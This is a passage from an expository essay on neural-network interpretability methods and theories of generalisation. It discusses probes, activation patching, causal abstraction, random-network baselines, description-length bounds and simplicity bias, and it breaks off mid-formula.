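However, the comparison favours the bred network. Visitors chose among randomly altered networks, which probably selected for lineages where alterations had sensible effects. The trained network only had to match one fixed picture, so it gained little from using the same mechanism for both halves.

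#### Does it carry over to large models?

Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models comes mostly from behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's hand with one. It could also replace chosen numbers in a sequence but not chosen words in a sentence.

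These examples are weak evidence of fracture. Replacing words can make a sentence ungrammatical, which replacing numbers in a sequence can't, so the two tasks differ in more than their content. Correct answers wouldn't rule fracture out either, since the trained network draws a perfect skull despite its fractured representation, so settling the question requires examining the model's internal representations.

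Feucht and colleagues provide such evidence, which partly contradicts the hypothesis. They found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer, that help add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. If addition were fractured, each of these tasks would have its own neurons. The model was less reliable at converting the sum back into a month. When it got a month question wrong, copying its internal state into an addition prompt still revealed the correct sum in 63% of trials. A model can therefore use the same mechanism across tasks for one step and still handle the next step poorly.

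### A measurement that would decide

Huh and colleagues summarise their view with a line adapted from Tolstoy, "all strong models are alike". The two skull networks are equally good at their task but are not alike. This doesn't refute Huh and colleagues, who limit their claim to systems that do well on many tasks. The disagreement is about whether doing well on many tasks forces large models to organise their computations in similar ways, or whether good performance can hide the disorder found in the trained skull network.

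Similarity scores can't answer this, because they compare activations without changing anything. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two representations can match on everything researchers observe and still differ when researchers intervene. A better test would disable the components a model uses for one kind of addition, such as adding prices, and measure how much its accuracy falls on that and on another kind, such as adding dates. If accuracy falls by 40 points for prices and 36 for dates, most of the mechanism is shared. A fall of only 4 points for dates would suggest separate copies. Damage to unrelated abilities would indicate entanglement.

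Researchers could repeat this for many operations in models of increasing size and compare the ratios with the models' nearest-neighbour scores. If the two rise together, convergence comes with better organisation, as Huh and colleagues' argument implies. If the scores rise while the ratios stay low, Kumar and colleagues are right that similar activations can hide fractured mechanisms. Kumar and colleagues also suggest a smaller experiment, training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether symmetry begins to appear in its early layers.

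## How to tell a real representation from an artefact of the method

Supporters of directions, neurons and shapes can all cite experiments in which their method found the structure they were looking for. Such a result supports their view only if the method would not have found that structure in a network that lacks it. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) describes a method that compares the image regions that activate a neuron with a fixed list of concepts. Researchers used it to find an "airplane" neuron in a network that classifies scenes such as hangars. The method can only return concepts on the list, so the best match may still be wrong. People who inspect the regions themselves may see a plane where the network detects a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

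### Probes and control tasks

Researchers look for parts of speech in a language model by training a probe, a small predictor that takes the vector the model computes for a word and predicts the word's part of speech. They train the probe on labelled sentences and measure its accuracy on new ones. High accuracy may mean that the model has computed the part of speech. But the vector may merely identify the word, in which case the probe has learned that "table" is usually a noun.

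In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to tell how much of a probe's score could come from such memorising. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "table" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

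| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points to the probe's accuracy on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one, can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes words easier to identify.

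*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, still recommends control tasks, but they have known weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table, with no learned parameters, would solve the control task for every word in the training set. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, so selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same vectors. Even a very selective probe can't show that the model uses the information, which is why Harding's tests also require an intervention.

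### Ablation and patching

Ablation means removing an activation, usually by setting it to zero or its average, and running the rest of the network. If the output gets worse, it depended on that activation. But a component may never normally output zero, so the damage may come from putting later layers into a state they never otherwise reach. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes this objection, which also applies to averages, and an alternative that substitutes the activation from another real input.

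Activation patching uses such substitutions. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model stores whether a subject is plural:

1. Run the model on "The keys next to the counter" and save its activations. Say the score for "are" is 3 points above the score for "is".
2. Run it on "The key next to the counter", where the difference is −3.
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the first.
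4. Measure the difference again. If it is now 2.4, the patch has restored 5.4 of the 6 points, or 90%.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this direction "denoising" and explains that it tests whether the activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. The reverse, "noising", puts the singular activation into the plural run and tests whether the original activation was *necessary*.

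Noising and denoising can disagree. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two neurons, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. When the input is 1, setting A to 0 (noising) doesn't change the output, because B is still 1. When the input is 0, setting A to 1 (denoising) changes the output. Someone who only tried noising would conclude that A does nothing. Large models also contain backups like this, so if ablating a component has no effect, that doesn't prove the component is unused.

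### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests a whole hypothesis about how a network computes something. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of two-digit addition. The hypothesis is that the model adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and separately records whether to carry a one. Adding 27 + 64 to get 91 requires a carry, but adding 18 + 11 does not. Giving the first sum the second sum's carry, and changing nothing else, would make this algorithm return 81. The researcher makes the corresponding swap inside the network and checks whether it also returns 81. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree.

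Researchers rarely know in advance where a network might store the carry. Distributed alignment search therefore trains a map, usually a rotation, that expresses the activation in new coordinates. Training adjusts the map until swapping one or more of those coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts.

| Method | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations carry information about the property | Whether the network uses it |
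| Ablation | The output depends on this component | What the component represents |
| Patching | This state carries a difference between the two prompts that affects the output | Which of their differences matters |
| Causal abstraction | The network responds to these swaps as the algorithm would | Whether another algorithm fits as well, and whether the network normally works this way |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining these methods. The evidence for a circuit is strong if patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Patching unrelated states should not restore the behaviour.

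### False hits from a wide search

Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, none of them related to French. A researcher tests each one for a link with French text and accepts any result that would occur by chance only 1% of the time. On average, about 41 neurons (4,096 × 0.01) will pass by chance. A researcher who looks only at those 41 may find them a convincing set of French neurons.

The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.01/4,096, or about 0.0000024. This keeps the chance of even one false hit to at most 1%, but makes weak, real links easier to miss. A researcher can instead retest the 41 neurons on new texts, where an average of 0.4 would pass the same 1% threshold if all 41 had first passed by chance. Trying several layers, prompts or kinds of direction adds tests, even if the researcher publishes only the best result.

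"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures.

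The 2025 paper repeats the exercise with a BERT whose weights are all random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, many of the main axes of its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. The correlations should no longer be significant after correcting for the number of tests. The probe is a harder case because it really does predict whether a review is positive, but not from anything the network learned.

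### Comparison with random networks

For such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes replacing chance with a different baseline. The researcher applies the same method to B random versions of the network and computes

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If none of 100 random versions matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or just under 1%. The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe result:

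- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing, but on no layer did they significantly beat probes on the random versions. The gap widened in later layers, and the experiment used only 1,000 sentences, so it doesn't rule out that BERT learns something about sentiment.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers beat the random versions. The other layers also contain the information, but much of it is already in the vectors for individual words and survives random processing.
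- **Places.** In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the vectors for place names predict about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude before any layer has processed them. After passing through random layers, they predict about 38%. The final trained layers did better than this by a modest but statistically very clear margin.

Random baselines therefore separate what a network has computed from what was already in its input. They don't show that a representation is absent.

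Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues had instead randomised parts of the autoencoder. A language model described each sampled dictionary entry, then used the description to judge whether marked words in a passage activated that entry. In many settings the descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones, especially among the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random vector.

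This result may come from the text itself, since most words are rare and random layers may preserve enough of the differences between them for an autoencoder to recover. An entry that responds only to "serendipitous" is easy to describe but requires no learned computation. Heap and colleagues did find that entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few, a difference the scores hadn't captured. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing learned in trained models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers found higher scores for trained models than for random ones.

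Claims about geometry need a baseline as well. Lee and colleagues recount that researchers reported perpendicular directions for causally separable concepts, but that others then weakened this evidence by showing that the directions for random concepts are nearly perpendicular too. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in magnitude.

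### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even when a network clearly differs from a random one, more than one explanation of how it works may fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this from simpler steps, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

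The network was small enough to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed the function perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a series of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which gives 45,543 explanations in total. In a second test, two candidate algorithms were chosen first and then looked for in the network. Both fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with a combined total of 159 perfect mappings.

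Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons. Some of the 85 circuits may therefore be real duplicates, like neurons A and B in the example above. This makes the totals less alarming, but it doesn't help us choose between two different algorithms that both fit perfectly.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Large language models are much bigger but also learn many more tasks, so these experiments don't show how serious the problem is for them.

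#### Maps that do the work themselves

Causal abstraction has a further weakness if there is no limit on how complicated the map between network and algorithm can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, such a map can fit any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations, which lets the map work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation, computes the algorithm's intermediate value, and outputs a new activation that makes the later layers give the required answer.

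They also showed that training can find such maps. Their task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm fitted Pythia models with random weights perfectly, even though those models can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress during training.

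Restricting the map to linear functions may help, but the 2026 paper by Sutter and colleagues shows that linear maps can also mislead. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for a male subject and 1 for a female one. The second makes the model choose a plural verb when it is positive. "The man" is (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" is (1, −0.5), so both get a singular verb. If we replace only the man's component along the diagonal between the two axes with the woman's, which is √2 higher, we add √2 × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (1, 1) to his activation. It becomes (0, 0.5), so the model chooses a plural verb. This wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

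Sutter and colleagues use the term "parasite feature" for the result of a map that connects a direction that only distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that only steers the output. They found one in Pythia-1B, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

The carry in addition is a more plausible hypothesis than gender determining whether an English verb is plural. Using the same kind of map, the researchers found a "carry" in Llama 3.1 8B that passed the swap test. When they removed the two dimensions involved, however, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% normally. Other components may have compensated, but this is good evidence that the model doesn't depend on those dimensions to add. For both gender and the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. For ordinary agreement between a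 singular or plural subject and its verb, the two directions could be aligned.

### Ways to narrow the choice

Random baselines take little enough compute to use routinely. According to "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability", 20 random versions are enough to reach a p-value below 5%, and many of the variants need no retraining. The right baseline depends on the question. Randomising the layers but keeping the word vectors tests what the layers add, while shuffling the labels tests what the probe could achieve by itself.

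Researchers can also state rival hypotheses and look for an intervention for which they predict different results. In the network with neurons A and B, a circuit containing only A and one containing only B both reproduce the normal output perfectly. They are equally simple, so preferring the simplest circuit doesn't help choose between them. But if the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, while the B-only circuit predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the A-only circuit in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both neurons. In a large model, the hard part is knowing which interventions would distinguish the hypotheses.

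Limiting the map rules out many bad explanations but may miss information that a network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to set this limit and recommend deciding case by case. Testing the map on new inputs is a partial check. When they trained a map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had memorised the names. But an artefact can pass this test too, as the parasite features did when they worked on held-out examples.

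Some researchers doubt that a unique explanation is necessary. Méloux and colleagues point out that two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, posit different things but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that predicts what an intervention will do. That is reasonable for control, but a researcher who claims that the model *computes* the answer in one particular way needs evidence against the alternatives.

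### Which earlier findings hold up

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one of the best-supported earlier findings, because erasing the count and replacing it both had the predicted effects. A chance correlation probably wouldn't produce both. Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons for verb agreement also passed tests in both directions, so the model is unlikely to have a complete backup elsewhere. Their hand-picked circuit for the Dallas question is less well supported, because selecting different neurons might lead to a different explanation.

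The evidence partly supports the weekday circles. Interventions showed that later layers of Mistral 7B use the circle to identify the starting day. But the idea that models add months by rotating around a circle did badly when Feucht and colleagues tested it against a rival explanation.

Heap and colleagues' result weakens any argument for dictionaries or labelled neurons that rests on good descriptions alone, including the high ratings for entries in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary. This is less of a problem for experiments that change activations, such as the steering of that model's code-error entry and Tigges and colleagues' test of replacing activations with values guessed from descriptions. Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job needs to be compared with the result of the same audit on a copy of Qwen3-32B with random weights. Probes for game-board positions and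 for whether a statement is true need such baselines too.

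## The view that networks generalise because they prefer simple functions

Knowing everything a network represents would not explain why training produced a network that works on inputs it never saw. An enormous number of functions fit any training set, and nearly all of them give wrong answers on other inputs. A popular explanation for why training finds a function that generalises is that networks are biased towards simple functions, which tend to be right. There is good evidence for the bias, but it is harder to explain why simple functions should give the right answers for photographs or sentences.

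### The classical account

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a function that does well on a sample will also do well on new examples from the same source. The classical approach is to limit the set of functions a learner can choose from. If the set is small, it is unlikely that any of them fits the sample by luck. A standard measure of a set's size, or capacity, is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of points that functions in the set can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can split three points into any two groups if the points aren't in a row, but can't do this for any set of four points. If the VC dimension is finite and the sample is large enough, training error is probably close to true error for every function in the set at once.

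The number of parameters is a poor guide to capacity. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) mentions the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter but infinite VC dimension, because a large α makes the curve oscillate fast enough to produce any labelling of suitably spaced points.

A related bound measures functions by the length of their descriptions. For one function chosen in advance, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error on n independent examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). A learner chooses after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover all functions at once. To achieve this, one fixes a code beforehand in which every function has a description in bits and no description is the beginning of another. A function with a K-bit description gets a failure allowance of δ × 2⁻ᴷ, and in such a code the allowances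 add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to the allowance and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With a million training examples, δ = 0.05 and a model that compresses to 100,000 bits, K ln 2 is about 69,315 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the gap between training error and true error is at most √(69,318 / 2,000,000), or about 0.19. A model with 5% training error therefore has a true error of at most about 24%, with 95% confidence. If a model instead has ten million weights stored at 32 bits each, K is 320 million and the bound on the gap is about 10.5. That bound is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Even with no training errors, the bound is informative only if the model's description takes fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example.

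### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how badly the classical account fits real networks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and then trained them again after replacing every label with a random one. These are the results without any regularisation, the usual measures against overfitting:

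| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| MLP with three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |

A larger Inception network even learned 95% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

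A set of functions that can fit any labels is too large for the classical bounds to be informative. Counting only the functions that gradient descent reaches doesn't solve this, because gradient descent found the functions that fit the random labels. Regularisation doesn't explain the network's generalisation either. Two common techniques raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%, so most of its success didn't depend on them. Since the network and the training procedure were the same for true and random labels, the difference between 86% and 10% test accuracy must come from the data.

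Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, but test error rose gradually with the share of random labels. The networks had evidently learned the real pattern while memorising the random labels.

### Double descent and benign overfitting

A model can fit the noise in its training data exactly and still learn the underlying pattern well, which is called benign overfitting. In a related phenomenon called double descent, a model's error on new data first falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak, then falls again. The peak is roughly where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example.

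A linear model with a single training example shows how this can happen. The model multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose that the right answer is always 0, but the training example x has the mistaken label 1. The minimum-norm solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that fits this example exactly, is w = x/‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared features of x.

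- With one feature, whose value in the training example is 0.1, the weight has to be 10. For a new input with the value 1, the model predicts 10.
- With a second feature, whose value is 1, the weights are about 0.10 and 0.99. For the new input (1, 1), the model predicts about 1.09.
- With a hundred such extra features, each 1 or −1, their weights are all about 0.01 in size. If the features of a new input have random signs, the contributions mostly cancel, and the prediction is typically about 0.1 away from zero.

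All three models fit the wrong label perfectly. The label does the most damage in the first model, because only one set of weights fits the training data. The third model spreads the error so thinly that it hardly affects predictions on new inputs.

The same spreading would ruin a real pattern if its features were as weak as the others. Suppose instead that the right answer equals the first feature, which is 10 in the training example, and that there are twenty irrelevant features of 1 or −1. The minimum-norm solution gives the first feature a weight of 0.83 and each of the others a weight of 0.083 or −0.083. A new input with 10 as its first feature gets a prediction of about 8.3, give or take 0.4. Overfitting can therefore be benign when the pattern lies in a few strong features and the noise can spread over many weak ones.

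Gradient descent finds this solution without an explicit penalty on the norm. Zhang and colleagues show that, in a linear model, each step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights. Weights that start at zero therefore remain a combination of training inputs, and the minimum-norm solution is the only such combination that fits all the labels. When they fitted a related model exactly to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, its test error was 1.2%. But a smaller norm doesn't guarantee a lower error. With different image preprocessing, the norm rose from about 220 to 390 while the error halved to 0.6%.

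*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimates that researchers understand about 95% of double descent. The remaining problem is to determine when fitting noise is harmless in models more complicated than linear ones. In practice, fitting noise is often slightly harmful.

### Where a bias towards simplicity could come from

#### Random weights

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed that networks favour simple functions before any training. They used a small network with seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible input combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, which gives 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They gave the network random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each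 function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. Instead, some appeared many times, and these were the ones that a standard compression method could describe briefly. The researchers estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude.

Showing that this bias causes good generalisation requires changing it. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) changed it using another type of neuron, for which larger initial weights weaken the bias. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. A learner choosing at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training half did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, networks with a strong bias did well, while those with a weaker bias made many more errors. Both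 did poorly on very complex targets.

Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. This wasn't enough because the number of functions with a K-bit description grows like 2ᴷ. If each function has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, all levels of complexity are about equally likely in total. If the probability falls only like 2^(−0.8K), the total for each level grows like 2^(0.2K), so functions of 100 bits are together about a million times as likely as those of 0 bits. A slightly weaker bias can therefore leave the learner with mostly complex functions.

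It is less clear how much of the initial bias remains after training. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 from initial weights of many sizes. With plain gradient descent and small steps, every version reached at least 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. With Adam, a common method that adapts the step size for each weight, the gap between the best and worst test accuracy shrank to 4.3 points. A well-tuned version of gradient descent removed the gap and reached 94.2%. Das and colleagues varied only the size of the initial weights, so a preference for simple functions may well survive in these networks. But their results are evidence against the view that training is a neutral search that merely passes on the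 bias of random weights.

#### Gradient descent

The minimum-norm result is the clearest case of a bias that comes from the training procedure. The evidence for such a bias in deep networks is mostly observational. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists studies in which networks learned coarse structure before they memorised noise, and slowly varying functions before rapidly oscillating ones. A network that learns in this order and stops changing once it fits the data may never reach the more complicated functions.

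There is also evidence that networks can generalise without gradient descent. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites experiments by Chiang and colleagues, who instead drew random weights until some happened to fit the training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with gradient descent. This method, called guess and check, is feasible only for small problems, so the experiments don't show how much gradient descent contributes to generalisation in a large language model.

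#### Flat and degenerate minima

A minimum is a setting of the weights at which small changes don't reduce the training error. It is flat if the weights can move some distance without the error rising much. Flat minima take up more of the space of possible weights, so random search and gradient descent are both more likely to find them. Their weights can also be described more briefly, because they don't have to be as precise. A weight between 0 and 1 needs about ten binary digits if it must be correct to within 0.001, but only about three if it can be off by 0.1.

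Flatness is difficult to measure, however. A network that computes w₂ × ReLU(w₁x) gives the same outputs for w₁ = w₂ = 1 as for w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the output by 10% in the first case and doubles it in the second. The same function can therefore look flat or sharp depending on which weights the network uses to compute it.

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, uses a measure that such rescaling doesn't affect. In a neural network, many settings of the weights give the same function, so the best settings often form lines or surfaces, which may cross. The theory considers the volume of weight space in which the error is within ε of its minimum. As ε approaches zero, this volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. A smaller λ means more of the space is nearly optimal. The table shows the calculation for two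 weights between −1 and 1, whose possible values form a square with an area of 4.

| Error | Best settings | Area with error below 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | A point | 0.0003 | 1 |
| w₁² | A line | 0.04 | ½ |
| (w₁w₂)² | Two crossing lines | 0.22 | ½ |

The last error function is that of a tiny network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and whose correct output is 0. Its region is the largest because a logarithmic factor adds to the effect of λ.

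For a Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting of the weights by how well it fits the data, Watanabe proved that the regions that count most are those with the smallest value of

n × (training loss) + λ ln n.

Suppose a simple solution's λ is 50 lower than an accurate solution's, but its loss per example is 0.001 higher. With 10,000 examples, its extra loss totals 10, less than the roughly 460 it gains from its smaller λ, so the simple solution dominates. With a million examples, the extra loss is 1,000 and the gain is about 690, so the accurate solution dominates. In a conventional statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2. In a neural network it can be far smaller, so a network with many weights can be simple in a precise sense. But the theorem is about Bayesian learning with very large samples, and gradient descent doesn't weigh all settings in this way. Researchers can also only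 estimate λ for large networks.

### Bounds that tell us something

The description-length bound failed above because it counted every bit of every weight. Wilson points out that trained networks often compress to a small fraction of their original size. One can therefore train a network, compress it, and put the compressed file's size and the model's training error into the formula. The resulting bound holds whichever optimiser was used.

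The same formula can distinguish learning from memorising. If a network has fitted 50,000 random labels from ten classes, anyone with the network and the images can recover the labels. The labels contain 50,000 × log₂10, or about 166,000, bits of information, so no description of the network can be much shorter than that. The formula then gives a gap of about 1.07, which is uninformative, as it should be for a network that misclassifies about 90% of new images. A network trained on the true labels can have a much shorter description.

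Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used this approach in 2022 to prove, with at least 95% confidence, that a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6%. The bound is "non-vacuous", meaning that it rules out error rates that would otherwise be possible. Later work extended such bounds to language models with billions of parameters, adapting the mathematics because a language model's loss has no upper limit and the tokens in a text aren't independent. Some of these bounds become tighter as models grow, since larger trained models can be more compressible. Wilson considers the reason for this an open question.

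#### Is deep learning mysterious?

Wilson concludes that double descent, benign overfitting and the success of very large models never required a new theory of generalisation, because simple models behave in the same way. One example is a polynomial with powers up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty that grows with the power. It fits a line to data that lie on a line, because higher powers are penalised more heavily, but it uses those powers to fit pure noise exactly. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent almost anything but uses a complicated function only when simpler ones do not fit the data. Another standard model, the Gaussian process, reproduces the results that Zhang and colleagues obtained with partly random labels.

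This is a convincing reply to the claim that networks break the laws of statistics, but it explains less about why networks are so good. Wilson accepts that they are unusual in learning their own measures of similarity and in handling many kinds of data. In the table of Zhang and colleagues' results, the MLP and the Inception network had similar numbers of parameters and both fitted the training data, yet the MLP's test accuracy was 52% and Inception's was 86%. A general preference for simplicity doesn't explain that difference. Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why large networks generalise at all from the question of why some generalise better than others, and offer an answer only to the first.

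### The dispute over Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simpler hypothesis, other things being equal. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that researchers have changed what this principle applies to. Classical theory proves that learning from a simple *class* of functions probably gives a small gap between training and true error, whatever the data are about. Even a short list of very complicated functions counts as a simple class, because it has low capacity, so the guarantee covers it too. The newer accounts appeal instead to simple *individual* functions, such as those with a small norm or a short description. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, no comparable theorem connects that kind of simplicity to generalisation, and calling it "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like an established principle.

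They add that how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. A code can assign a one-bit codeword to a random-looking string of 128 digits and a long codeword to a string of 128 zeros, and the learning problem doesn't determine which code is right.

The description-length bound is an apparent counterexample because it applies to an individual function. It proves that a particular compressed network generalises, but it doesn't explain why networks that fit photographs should be compressible. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the bound is tight only if functions that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the chosen code. They add that Lotfi and colleagues attribute this to the structure of real datasets. The derivation of the bound supports them. Only a few functions can have short descriptions, so a good fit by one of them is unlikely to be luck. The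 same reasoning would hold for a code that gave bizarre functions short descriptions, provided that the code was fixed in advance and one of those functions fitted the data.

An explanation of generalisation has to include some claim about the data. The boldest claim is that the world itself is simple, which Sterkenburg and colleagues consider too sweeping to explain much. Another possibility is that people make data simple when they select, label and standardise it, though this is less plausible for text gathered from the internet. Batterman and Woodward argue more narrowly that natural images have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. This seems the most promising proposal because researchers can test it one kind of data at a time, although it doesn't offer a general law of learning.

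A measure of simplicity that predicts generalisation would also help. The 2026 study by Zhang, Li and colleagues follows a network's output along a straight line between two inputs and fits a polynomial to it. The study's "effective degree" is higher when higher powers contribute more to the fit. If the polynomial's degree-1 part has a coefficient of 0.9 and its degree-5 part has one of 0.1, the normalised effective degree is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Among differently trained versions of an image classifier, a lower effective degree went with a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, and it predicted this gap better than flatness or the norm of the weights. Effective degree gives "simple" a definite meaning, but its link to generalisation remains a correlation found on particular kinds of data.

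### Tasks that suit the bias and tasks that don't

If the bias towards simple functions works because it matches the data, it should fail on data it doesn't match. Mingard and colleagues saw this in their seven-input networks, where a strong bias lost its advantage as the target became more complex. Any such bias must lose its advantage on some targets, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that all learners do equally well when averaged over every possible target.

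There is also evidence that the simplicity bias does not suit some practical tasks. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues, who traced the bias largely to the ReLU function. They found ReLU networks nearly optimal for classifying images but less suitable for other tasks, such as learning from tabular data. This supports the view that the simplicity bias causes success on tasks it suits, but counts against treating it as a universal reason to trust neural networks.

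### Inputs unlike the training data

All the bounds above concern in-distribution generalisation. The blood-test classifier that learned to recognise students could have had a short description and a low bound on its error, but that bound would not have applied to patients elsewhere.

A preference for simplicity may even make such failures more likely. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a problem engineers have failed to solve for decades is unlikely to have a trivial solution. If a very simple model appears to solve it, the model is probably using a superficial cue (a shortcut) that will fail in other conditions.

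Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a more precise account, in which the outcome depends on the amount of data. They treat a learner as choosing the rule with the smallest total cost,

L + N × D,

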